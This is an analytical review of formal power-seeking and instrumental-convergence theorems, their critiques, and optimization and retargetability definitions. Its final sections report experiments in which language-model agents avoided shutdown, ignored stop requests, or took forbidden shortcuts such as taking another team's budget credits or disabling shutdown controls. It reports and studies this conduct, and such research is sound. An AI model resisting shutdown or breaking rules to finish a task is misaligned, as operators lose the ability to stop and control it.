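Real targets often specify some features of the world and leave others open. For example, if a robot can be on or off and moves a ball among ten positions, there are 20 possible configurations. The target "ball in the lowest position" contains two of them, one with the robot on and one with it off. Although the target covers only a tenth of the configurations, it allows the robot to be off once the ball is in place. The same is true of the targets for the other nine positions.

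If we instead drew two of the 20 configurations at random as the target, there would be about a 24% chance that neither had the robot off, in which case the target would require the robot to stay on. A target that specifies only the ball's position is equally small but never requires this, because it doesn't restrict the robot's state.

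## Available choices and symmetries in the environment

Proposition 6.9 and theorem 6.13 compare two actions by the futures each makes available, and they hold only in environments where those futures match in a precise way.

### What a relabelled copy requires

Both results require an exact copy, with the same length for every loop and the same probability for every outcome, although theorem 6.13 ignores steps that the agent takes only once. The conclusions about optimal behaviour also require that the agent's other options share no states with either side.

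An irreversible fork meets these conditions if the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions can't be undone. They also expect copies in environments with a regular layout. For example, suppose a robot can move freely among the positions in three identical rooms. Its final position is a room number plus a place in the room, and changing the room number turns the outcomes in one room into those in another. If a one-way door leads to one room and a second leads to the other two, the theorem implies a tendency to choose the second door.

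Permanent shutdown is the easiest case, because its outcome is automatically separate from the rest. Turner said in an online discussion that he focused on survival partly because it let him avoid explaining the conditions in the limited space of a paper.

### Random ghosts and near-symmetry

In a long online discussion with Turner, one critic listed environments where the theorems might not apply, including random environments, environments with loops, states with a reversible action, and states where only the less powerful action leads to a loop of a certain length. The critic's main complaint was that hardly any reader could tell where the theorems applied, because understanding them meant working through about twenty definitions. Turner agreed that the paper needed a plainer explanation but maintained that the results hold in every finite Markov decision process that meets the stated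 conditions.

The critic's best example was a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random. If Pac-Man walks into a ghost now, the game is certain to end on one particular screen. If he escapes, no policy can guarantee a particular final screen, because the screen shows where the ghosts are. Relabelling the screens can't turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the outcomes available after escaping include no copy of the outcome of dying now, and the corollary about shutdown doesn't apply.

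A little randomness can make the option with fewer choices better under most arrangements of reward. In a smaller example, not taken from the discussion, going left always leads to final state A. Going right lets the agent aim for B or C, but a tenth of the time it ends up in the one it didn't aim for. Suppose two of the three states have a reward of 1 and the third has 0. If A has the 0, going right is better. If B or C has it, going left gives 1 and going right gives 0.9 on average. Left is therefore better under two of the three arrangements, which would be ties without the randomness.

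Turner replied that environments with almost the right symmetry should almost obey the theorems. He gave a rough argument for uniformly distributed rewards, not a proof. The small example fits his claim. With independent uniform rewards, going right is better about 63% of the time, compared with 67% if the agent always ended up where it aimed. If the three rewards are all different, going left is better for more of their permutations only when the middle reward is in the top tenth of the range between the lowest and the highest. That happens 10% of the time, so going right is still better for most permutations in 90% of orbits. But the theorems' result is meant to hold for every orbit, and some orbits violate it however small the randomness is.

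But randomness alone doesn't break the symmetry. Suppose an agent can enter one pair of states on the left or either of two pairs on the right, and from then on a fair coin decides at each step which state of the pair it is in. The pairs are exact copies of one another, so theorem 6.13 applies and favours the right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "irregular stochasticity" can make the required similarity hard to satisfy, and they leave almost-similar sets of outcomes to future work. The critic's broader claim that the theorems generally don't apply to random environments is fair for most realistic ones, because their randomness is rarely this regular.

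### Loops and reversible actions

The theorems can apply to environments with loops, such as the eight-state environment, which has one on each side. They stop applying when a loop on the smaller side has no counterpart on the larger. For example, going left might commit the agent to circling through three states forever, while going right lets it settle in either of two rooms. No relabelling turns a three-state loop into a single room. With independent uniform rewards, going right is still better about 72% of the time. But if one of the five states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, going left is better in three of the five possible arrangements, because the reward is in the loop. This supports the critic's point about loops of a certain length.

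The critic's warning about reversible actions is too broad. The corollary still applies to a robot that can walk back and forth through a building and also has an off switch, because switching off is irreversible and the robot could settle in many other places. The theorems can't be used to compare a step east with a step west, since the robot can reach the same long-run outcomes after either step, which makes both average-optimal for every reward function. The part of proposition 6.9 about POWER also requires less than the critic's wording suggests, since it only requires that the agent can't return from the smaller side.

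The discussion also covered an environment with five places to settle, which the agent reaches one after another. Suppose it can stay in each or move on, but never go back. With independent uniform rewards, the first place is the best of the five 20% of the time. Moving on is therefore average-optimal for 80% of reward functions, even though it lowers the agent's POWER at $\gamma = 1$ from 5/6 to 4/5 by giving up one option.

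Turner answered with a rule of thumb that combines proposition 6.12 and theorem 6.13. An action tends both to be optimal and to gain POWER if the loops it leads to include a copy of the loops the alternative leads to, and the two sets don't overlap. A single state where the agent can stay counts as a loop. In the chain, an agent that waits one step at the first place can still reach all five places, including the four it could reach by moving on, so the sets overlap and the rule doesn't apply.

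Turner and the critic also disagreed about the robot and the vase. The critic observed that swapping "broken" and "intact" turns every reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so there are equally many of each and no general tendency to preserve vases. Turner replied that he had stated his claim too loosely and meant only that most optimal policies won't break the vase immediately. They might still break it eventually, depending on how finely the model divides the final states.

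### How the states are drawn

Results about shutdown also depend on how much detail the model records. Suppose the robot that moves a ball among ten positions can also switch itself off permanently at any time. If the model records the ball's position after the robot is off, there are 20 final states, ten with the robot on and ten with it off. With independent uniform rewards, the robot is on in the best final state 50% of the time. If the model of the same robot merges the ten "off" states into one, there are 11 final states, and the robot is on in the best one 91% of the time.

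In the detailed model, switching off at once is still rarely the best choice, because it leaves the ball where it is, which is the best final state only 5% of the time. So "avoids shutdown" can mean that an agent delays shutdown or that it never accepts it, and a model can support the first claim without supporting the second.

The critic extended this by adding a log of past actions to each state. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, and the map of the environment becomes a tree. If the tree has the same number of branches everywhere and rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state has equal POWER. Turner accepted that instrumental convergence depends on the structure of the environment, so a complicated world with many people in it doesn't guarantee it.

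He gave an example of his own in which an agent can go up and survive or go down and die, and then chooses again between two actions. It can still choose after death, but its actions have no effect. If its goal depends on the full history of actions and observations, survival and death each lead to two possible histories, so surviving has no advantage. If the goal depends only on what the agent observes, the two histories after death count as one. Survival then leads to two of the three distinct outcomes, and it is the better choice under two thirds of the ways of assigning them three different values. If ten two-way choices followed the first, with each option leading to a different observation, the ratio of outcomes would be 1,024 to 1.

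Turner described instrumental convergence as absent for goals over histories of actions and observations, strong for goals over observation histories, and moderate for rewards on states. An average-reward goal over states depends only on where the agent ends up, and there are far fewer possible endings than histories.

### Dreamland

Thorstad argues against the theorems by changing the choice of states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can never leave once it enters. Inside Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

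If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either room of the eight-state environment. Proposition 6.9 then implies that most agents would choose to be put out of action by entering Dreamland, though it had seemed to show that they would resist this. Three states are enough to match the right side, provided the agent can also stay in each of them. With 97 states and independent uniform rewards, Dreamland contains the best place to settle about 97% of the time.

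Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems have two replies, both of which weaken their case. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easily fixed by telling artificial agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would realize that the dream states are much alike and would value them similarly. He has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it gives up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. If a million dream states can count as roughly one, then the fact that shutdown is one state gives little reason to expect agents to avoid it.

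The first reply seems weaker than the second. Adding Dreamland to the model doesn't change what any particular agent values, and an agent that earns reward for stacking boxes in a warehouse has no reason to leave the warehouse. But the same is true of shutdown, so a defender who rejects Dreamland on these grounds has to argue from what agents are likely to value, and the theorems don't provide that information.

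### Counting features instead of states

Turner addressed part of this problem by restricting which reward functions count. In practice, people reward systems for features of a situation, such as points scored or dots eaten, rather than assigning a separate number to each of a trillion states. Most permutations of a realistic reward function are too complicated for anyone to specify.

In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left to either of two final states, both marked with a triangle, or right to any of three, which are marked with circles or stars. If every state can have its own reward, Turner's theorems guarantee that at least half of the permutations of the rewards favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape, there are just three rewards to permute, and two of them belong to shapes on the right, so the guarantee rises to at least two thirds.

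Other features remove it. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, and that going left ends at $(-1,-1)$ and going right ends at $(1,1)$. With weights $a$ and $b$, the final rewards are

$$\text{left: } -(a+b) \qquad \text{right: } a+b$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes neither total. Every permutation favours going right if both weights are positive, and left if both are negative. So we can't say in general which direction most permutations favour, even though the map looks symmetrical.

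Turner's sufficient condition is that the features respect the symmetry of the environment. Swapping two states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features first and then swapping them. More generally, whenever a plausible goal favours the smaller side, the swapped goal must also be plausible. The argument fails if the designer would never choose the swapped goal.

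Turner also considered StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the resources held at the end. If every weight is negative, he expected training to produce an agent that throws away its resources and doesn't try to avoid losing. If any weight is positive, he expected the agent to gather that resource and stay in the game. He reasoned informally and didn't run an experiment, and he later added a warning that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifications of a trained system's goals.

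Defining reward over features gives a better version of the second reply to Thorstad. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on whether it is dreaming, is in the left room, or is in the right room. Dreaming then has the highest reward in a third of the permutations, whether Dreamland has one state or a million. But the choice of features has to be justified too. Turner noted that if the features record only whether an agent is alive or dead, a 1,000-to-1 preference for survival among raw reward functions could fall to 1 to 1. A defender can still argue by counting, but needs evidence about which features a real system's goals would depend on.

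### A basin has no menu of actions

Flint's definition treats an agent and its surroundings as one physical system, so it doesn't provide the options that the power-seeking theorems count. If the physics is deterministic, the theorems' set $\mathcal{F}(s)$ has only one member for every configuration $s$, so there is no second action whose future could contain a copy of the first action's future.

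If a ridge has one hollow on its left and three on its right, an agent standing on the ridge would have more options on the right, and most reward functions would favour going that way. A ball just to the left of the ridge would roll left without selecting among the hollows, even though the landscape has a suitable symmetry.

Perturbations can't take the place of actions, because they come from outside the system and the system has no control over them. This is true even if a push is hard enough to move the ball into another basin, which could be as irreversible as a fork in a Markov decision process.

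Actions can be defined once someone separates a controller from the rest of the system, which is easier for a robot than for a tree because the robot has higher duality. If the robot's motor commands are treated as actions, what each makes possible depends on the valley, the tools in it and the off switch. Suppose the valley contains a workshop that the robot can reach only by crossing a bridge that will soon collapse. The robot may still get the ball to the bottom as reliably as it did without the workshop, but it now faces an irreversible choice. Its basin and target set don't specify whether such a choice exists.

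### Dummy dimensions

The basin definition also depends on how someone describes the system, but in a different way. A reader of Flint's essay pointed out that one could add any number of dummy variables to a configuration space and specify that they all return to zero after each step. Ten such variables, each either 0 or 1, would make the basin 1,024 times as large without enlarging the target set. Measured by the ratio of basin size to target size, the system would look like a much stronger optimizer, although all it would do differently is reset the dummy variables.

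Flint requires configurations to be physical, which rules out variables that exist only on paper but still allows real ones that serve no purpose. The reader's less artificial example was a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. A computer that keeps clearing a large block of unused memory would raise the same problem.

The reader suggested choosing the simplest adequate configuration space, but suspected that the result would still depend on the observer's prior assumptions. Ideally, any two observers would agree on an optimizer's strength to within a fixed amount. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, has this property across programming languages. The reader doubted that a measure of optimization could have it.

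A wide basin of attraction is poor evidence that a system has many options. Its width measures how many starting points lead to the target states, and many of those points may differ in ways that affect nothing else. Adding dummy dimensions to a basin, for example, only makes the convergence look more impressive, whereas redrawing an MDP can change which action most reward functions favour.

### When power can rank options at all

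The problems so far come partly from the details of Markov decision processes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a more general model. An agent faces a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and each path ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility and can rank the outcomes in any way. It needn't discount the future or add up rewards over time.

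A plan for the whole tree assigns a probability to each outcome, and Tarsney calls this assignment a lottery. Options can then be compared by the lotteries that remain available after each. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utilities at random so that every permutation of them is equally likely, much as Turner and colleagues weight an orbit. He also requires that the draw not rule out any region of possible utilities.

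Tarsney proposes several definitions of power and argues that power in each sense is a convergent instrumental goal to some degree. He thinks sceptics such as Gallow and Thorstad have shown that the general claim lacks support but haven't disproved it. But he argues that neither power nor any other convergent goal can be used to rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, the question of which option gives more power has no answer without substantive information about what the agent wants.

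Suppose one option leads to outcome B with certainty, and another gives an even chance of A or C. If the agent values the three outcomes at 1, 0.9 and 0 in some order, the certain option is better in two thirds of the possible orders. If the values are 1, 0.1 and 0 instead, the gamble is better in two thirds of them. Permuting the values therefore doesn't settle which option most goals favour, because that depends on how close the middle value is to the best one.

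If one option includes every lottery that another offers, an agent can do at least as well with the first, whatever its utilities. Absolute power is the extreme case, since an agent that can bring about any outcome for certain can do at least as well as it could with any other option. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

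Suppose the same example has a third option that gives the agent near-absolute power. The agent picks any of the three outcomes and gets it 99% of the time, with the worst outcome otherwise. This option is worth 0.99 under both sets of values. It always beats the gamble, and it beats the certain option unless B is the agent's favourite. The middle value now matters only if it is within 2% of the best.

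Tarsney offers this as a partial defence of one premise in the argument for catastrophic risk, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. His prediction also requires an agent that has such an opportunity and chooses by expected utility. The square-root program meets neither condition, however wide its basin is.

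## Retargetability in the two frameworks

Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned policies. Turner and Tadepalli took a step toward this by replacing optimality with retargetability.

### Counting parameter settings

In the power-seeking theorems, a decision procedure takes a parameter $\theta$ and produces an outcome. The parameter might be a reward function, a number on a dial or the reward signal in a training run. The function $p(X\mid\theta)$ gives the probability that the outcome falls in the set $X$ when the parameter is $\theta$.

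Their main example reduces Pac-Man to three outcomes. Pac-Man can die immediately to a nearby ghost, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Let $A$ be the set containing only death, and $B$ the set containing the two fruits. Suppose the procedure picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
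|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns each of the two death rows into a fruit row, and so does swapping those of death and the apple. Together, the two swaps produce each of the four fruit rows exactly once.

Definition 3.3 covers the case of a single swap. A procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is one permutation $\phi$ such that, for every parameter $\theta$,

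$$p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta) > p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

In every orbit, at least as many parameters then favour $B$ as favour $A$, by the same pairing argument Turner and colleagues used for optimal policies.

Definition 3.5 extends this to $n$ permutations and sets three conditions. Each permutation must turn every parameter in the orbit that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. The new parameters must belong to the set of parameters under consideration. And different permutations must never produce the same new parameter, even when they start from different ones. Theorem 3.6 states that, within each orbit,

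$$\#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta') > p(A\mid\theta')\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta' : p(A\mid\theta') > p(B\mid\theta')\}$$

The proof is that every parameter that favours $A$ has $n$ variants of its own that favour $B$, so at least $n$ times as many parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the table, $n$ is 2, and four parameters favour $B$ while two favour $A$.

The ban on repeats prevents double counting. Suppose we also used a rotation that moves death's utility to the cherry, the cherry's to the apple and the apple's to death. It would turn the first row into the fifth, but the swap of death and the cherry already turns the second row into the fifth. The condition on allowed parameters matters when designers would use only some settings. If no designer would give a fruit a utility of 10, we don't count any of the four fruit rows.

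### Procedures that pass and fail

A procedure that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also passes the test. It picks death in the two rows where death has a utility of 0 and a fruit in the other four. A procedure that chooses each outcome with probability proportional to $e^u$, where $u$ is its utility, passes the test too. When death has a utility of 10, this procedure picks it about 99.3% of the time, and the same two swaps make a fruit the likely choice instead.

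A satisficing procedure accepts any outcome whose utility meets a threshold. If it picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3, it favours the fruits in the two rows where death has a utility of 0. In the other four rows, death and one of the fruits each have a probability of one half, so the procedure favours neither death nor the fruits. The theorem still holds because no row favours death.

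Turner and Tadepalli prove that any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options has the same tendency, if $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. The theorems therefore do not require optimality, but this general result still requires symmetry among the outcomes.

The random procedure ignores its parameter and gives each outcome a probability of one third, so the fruits together always have two thirds. No parameter makes it favour death, so the condition holds trivially. The "stubborn" procedure fails because it always picks death and no permutation changes that. A procedure that always picks the cherry also ignores its parameter, but it passes because it never favours death. Parametric retargetability from $A$ to $B$ therefore doesn't require the parameter to make any difference. It rules out procedures that favour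 $A$ and that no suitable permutation can make favour $B$.

### The argument from Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They argue from the structure of the game, without running an experiment, and give the longer proofs in an appendix.

At the start, the agent can move left, right, up or down, or jump. Suppose it picks the move with the highest immediate reward. If that move is down, swapping its reward with that of any other move changes the choice, so the procedure is retargetable away from "down" with $n = 4$. A rule that picks one of the five moves at random also satisfies the retargetability condition, even though it doesn't steer toward anything.

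Now suppose the agent will die unless it goes down. A procedure that is retargetable over moves will choose one of the other four moves and die under most of its settings. One that is retargetable over final outcomes will go down and survive under most settings, because more outcomes lie beyond the ladder. The prediction therefore depends on whether the parameter assigns value to moves or to their outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying, but also less useful to designers.

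The outcome is the screen that the agent sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room, because it can then have more combinations of points, items and locations. If a procedure always reaches the screen with the highest reward, the number of reward functions for which it leaves the room is at least $n$ times the number for which it stays, where $n$ is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

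No practical system searches through every sequence of 1,000 moves. Designers instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, guided by reward. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a reward that adds a fixed amount for each item the agent holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to get out of the first room. Changing the reward for a sword in another room doesn't affect what it learns, so nobody can retarget it away from the first room by changing the rewards for items.

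An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if all the items have positive and unequal values, a policy that stays with the key in the first room must come from training in which the key had a higher value than the sword. Swapping the two values produces a policy that leaves to get the sword. They also list holding both items as a possible result. A policy that found this result would leave the first room under any positive values, so the retargetability condition would hold without a swap. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much more of the game, should be even more retargetable.

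They speculate that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, because an algorithm has to be able to reach an outcome before a reward can direct it there. On this view, the agents of 2022 couldn't learn behaviour as complicated as resisting their designers, but sufficiently advanced training would produce power-seeking agents for most reward settings.

The part about ability is convincing, since an agent can't secure its own survival if it can't learn how. But ability alone doesn't determine what most reward settings favour. In the game, most settings favour leaving the room because most of the screens or items a reward can single out are outside it. Extending the conclusion to the real world requires a similar claim about the rewards people use and the outcomes those rewards distinguish.

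### A new target from a microscopic change

Retargetability in Flint's sense is a property of a single physical system. If a robot's task is to move a vase to a certain place, for example, changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the vase somewhere else. A tree is harder to retarget, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require editing the DNA in all of its cells at the same time.

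A system passes Flint's test if it steers robustly toward one target set before a microscopic change and toward any different one afterward. Turner and Tadepalli don't require steering. They fix two sets of outcomes in advance and compare how many parameter settings lead to each. Neither property implies the other. The rule that presses a random button passes Turner and Tadepalli's test but fails Flint's, because it has no target set for a microscopic change to replace.

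A thermostat shows the gap in the other direction. Suppose it controls an oil heater and stores one of ten settings, from 16 to 25 degrees, in electronic memory. The house and heater form an optimizing system within limits, because the room returns to the set temperature after someone briefly opens a window. Changing a few bits of memory changes the target temperature, so the system is physically retargetable. A reader of Flint's essay noted that making the sensor read too low also causes such a system to heat the room to a higher temperature.

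It is also parametrically retargetable from one set of temperatures to another. Let $A$ be "the room settles at 16 degrees" and $B$ be "it settles at one of the other nine temperatures". Swapping the setting of 16 with each of the others gives nine different settings that lead to $B$, so $n = 9$.

Now let $A$ be the outcomes in which the system uses only the oil in its tank, and $B$ the outcomes in which it secures more. There may be far more outcomes in $B$, since the system could get different amounts from different suppliers at different times. But all ten settings lead to $A$, because the thermostat can only turn the burner on and off. Permuting the settings doesn't change this, so the thermostat fails in the same way as the stubborn procedure. More oil would help keep the room at any of the ten target temperatures next month, but the thermostat never acts to get any.

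A robot with a freely writable goal can satisfy the retargetability condition. Suppose a household robot can order and pay for oil, and its memory holds a ranking, with no ties, of ten possible conditions of the house at the end of winter. The robot reliably brings about whichever condition it ranks highest. One condition can be reached with the oil already in the tank, and the other nine require more. If the robot ranks the condition that needs no more oil highest, swapping it with each of the others gives nine different rankings that lead the robot to order oil. The robot is therefore retargetable toward securing fuel with $n = 9$ and orders oil under 90% of the possible rankings.

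The example works because the robot can get oil, its memory accepts goals that require oil, and most of the conditions it can rank require oil. Physical retargetability guarantees none of these features. If the memory accepted only two goals and the tank already held enough oil for both, a microscopic change could still switch the robot from one goal to the other, but neither would lead it to order more oil.

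The theorem therefore supports a prediction about the whole range of rankings. If a manufacturer gave each of many such robots a different ranking and had no strong tendency to favour the one fuel-free condition, most of them would order oil. But a robot that ranks the fuel-free condition highest orders no oil, even though somebody could rewrite its goal.

### Goals that training leaves open

Training narrows the range of goals but may not reduce it to one. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions during training were optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit the training data. When Lauro Langosco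 and colleagues moved the coin in an earlier experiment, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place an agent in a situation it never encountered in training, where one action shuts it down. They assume it can't get back to any state it saw in training. Permuting the rewards of the unfamiliar states therefore doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data, so every permuted goal stays in the set. This satisfies the second condition of definition 3.5.

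The swaps exchange the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, which is one that some policy is certain to keep returning to. In their model, shutdown gives its reward only once, whereas a recurrent state gives its reward on every visit. Suppose the agent can either shut down or step into a room and stay there, and that shutdown has a reward of 20 and the room a reward of 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted number of visits to the room is

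$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$$

so the room is worth 10 and shutdown 20. After the swap, the room is worth 200 and shutdown 1. If there are $n$ recurrent states for which the discounted number of visits exceeds 1, there are $n$ swaps of this kind, and at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside. With three such states, that is at least three quarters.

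This result depends largely on shutdown giving its reward only once. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted number of visits rises to 100, and the agent prefers the room even before the swap. In the eight-state environment, by contrast, shutdown gives its reward at every step, so a reward of 20 against 1 would favour shutdown at any discount rate. Krakovna and Kramar also require that no reward be negative. If staying on brought negative rewards, more steps would lower the total, and shutting down could be the best option.

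They also assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that the environment is finite, and that the discount rate is high. Finally, they assume that the agent acts optimally on its learned goal in the new situation, although theorem 3.6 doesn't require optimality. As Tarsney argues, results that depend on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to a general claim of instrumental convergence.

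In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the random choice of goal, as he did to arguments from permuted values. He points out that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either. He argues that trained systems also learn general features of situations, so an agent with experience of shutdown requests may handle an unfamiliar one correctly.

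CoinRun supports part of each position. The agent learned a goal that its designers hadn't intended, and nothing in training would have revealed this. But the goal was simple and closely related to the intended one, nothing like a random assignment of rewards to unfamiliar states. As Krakovna and Kramar say, training leaves more than one goal open, but this example gives no reason to think those goals are equally likely.

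A basin definition has a similar problem with evidence. Someone who watches an agent reach the coin from a thousand starting points might conclude that its target set is "has the coin", but "is at the end of the level" fits the same observations. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only for starting points the observer hasn't tried.

### Reward and what a network pursues

In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli repeat Turner's warning against treating a reward function as a trained system's goal. Reward adjusts a network during training, but the network may not pursue reward, particularly in situations unlike those in training.

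Their theorem can accommodate this because it treats retargetability as a property of the training process, with the reward function as the parameter and the trained policy's behaviour as the outcome. The network need not represent or pursue reward, but swapping two rewards during training must still change its behaviour in the required way. They think different reward settings would instil different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities, but they label this as speculation.

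Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward, so the caution doesn't refute their argument. But the argument assumes that the agent has learned something equivalent to a reward function. It would not apply to a network that had learned habits with no consistent ranking of outcomes behind them.

### Shutdown requests to language-model agents

Recent experiments use agents built from language models, which receive a task in words and carry it out by issuing commands to a computer. Changing the instructions changes what the agent does and is easier than retraining the model, so the instructions can serve as a parameter.

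Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up with three leading models, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour by explaining more clearly how to comply.

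These models were retargetable in an ordinary sense, since a change of wording moved them from avoiding shutdown to accepting it. Theorem 3.6 would require changes that move models from accepting shutdown to avoiding it, and more of them than there are settings under which the models comply, which a few hand-picked instructions can't establish.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) varied both the task and the wording on a much larger scale. It inserted stop requests at ten points in each of 150 software tasks and recorded work sessions, using six wordings, such as a direct order, a production emergency or a warning about costs. With seven models, this gave 63,000 tests. The agents could check whether a request came from an authorized operator.

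The agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on which of three collections the task came from. The highest rate for any model in one collection was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, but its rate in another was only 0.9%. Some agents continued because they doubted the request was genuine, and others said that the task came first or was nearly finished. In a smaller set of runs with no way to check the request, Qwen's highest rate rose to 47.5%.

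This evidence bears on the assumption that one reward function contains everything an agent cares about. If an agent's only goal were to finish the task, it would have had a reason to continue in almost every test, because stopping left the task undone. The low rates suggest that the stop request usually outweighed the task, which fits Thorstad's distinction between what is useful to an agent and what it pursues.

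The agents may, however, have recognized the tests based on standard benchmarks as tests, since the other language models that Biyani and colleagues used as judges did so easily. All the goals came from the instructions, so the results don't show how an agent would act on an unintended goal acquired in training. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would still count as fully compliant.

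### Making the shortcut more useful

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested more directly whether agents respond to usefulness. They gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included taking credits from another team's budget and disabling controls that would shut a machine down. Each task had eight versions, which varied the instructions, permissions and circumstances, and there were 1,680 runs in total.

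Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling the agents that success was critical did not change the overall rate.

When the instructions permitted the shortcut, agents took it in about 8% of runs where it helped with the task and about 0.5% of runs where it didn't. This supports a weaker claim related to the optimality assumption, that these agents sometimes choose an action because it helps with the task. The result doesn't test the assumption about a range of goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that evidence of usefulness within a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals.

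Blocking the official procedure while still forbidding the shortcut had the largest effect, raising the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. In one of these tasks, GLM-5.1 covered a budget shortfall by transferring another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

In Flint's terms, the blocked procedure is a perturbation, and the target set is the states in which the task is completed. An agent that uses the shortcut has a larger basin of attraction than one that stops and reports the problem, because it can still reach the target set from the blocked state. By that measure of robustness, the agent that broke the rule was the stronger optimizer. In most of the blocked runs, however, the agents did not use the shortcut.

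## Extra premises that take robust steering to resource acquisition

An agent that takes another team's credits can finish its task from more situations than one that doesn't. But Flint's definition doesn't imply that an agent will take them, so an argument from robust steering to expansion needs further premises. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the power-seeking paper, supplied some in a comment on Flint's essay.

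### Tasks, performance and generality

Shah defines a task as an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target. For example, a robot solves the task of getting a ball to the bottom of a valley full of barriers if the ball gets there only with the robot's help. The object's performance is how quickly the system reaches the target and how robust the system is to perturbations. Its generality depends on how many tasks it can solve and how well. Shah has in mind tasks such as building a chair, not getting air molecules into a particular arrangement.

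He then argues that people will use more general systems for more economically useful tasks, and that these systems will also withstand more perturbations, possibly including attempts to turn them off. People might end up with a strong optimizing system for a task they didn't want done. Shah expects this to be bad because human values are fragile, meaning an outcome that leaves out part of what people care about can be worth very little to them.

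This argument adds the following premises to the basin definition:

- The system divides into an object and an environment, so we can ask what the same object would do somewhere else.
- The object can solve many tasks, and people give it more of them as it improves.
- Robustness increases with generality, and eventually covers the off switch.
- The target set differs from the one people wanted, and the difference matters a great deal.

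None of them mentions resources. Shah argues directly from robustness to resisting shutdown, and resource acquisition would have to enter the argument as a way of becoming more robust.

The premise about the off switch is the least secure. A robot that can get a ball past any barrier may still stop when someone cuts its power. Another reader of Flint's essay pointed out that flicking an off switch is a tiny physical change that can end the optimization, so we can't judge the size of a perturbation without knowing which part of the system does the optimizing. The same reader recalled the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between random and adversarial perturbations. An operator who wants a machine off is closer to the adversarial kind, since the operator can try again in a different way.

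Commercial demand gives some reason to expect the premise to hold. Flint wants AI systems that return to a stable configuration after damage to their own infrastructure, because he thinks present designs are brittle, and businesses would presumably pay for such systems. A system that recovers from every loss of power would also recover when its operators cut the power on purpose. But designers can make a machine restart after a power failure and stay off after an authorized command, so generality alone doesn't determine whether a system would recover from a deliberate shutdown.

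Shah also noted that behaviour is a poor guide to ability. He could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't, so nobody could discover that ability by watching him. Similarly, if a system shuts down whenever someone asks, we can't tell whether it could resist just by watching it.

### Having a basin and seeking a larger one

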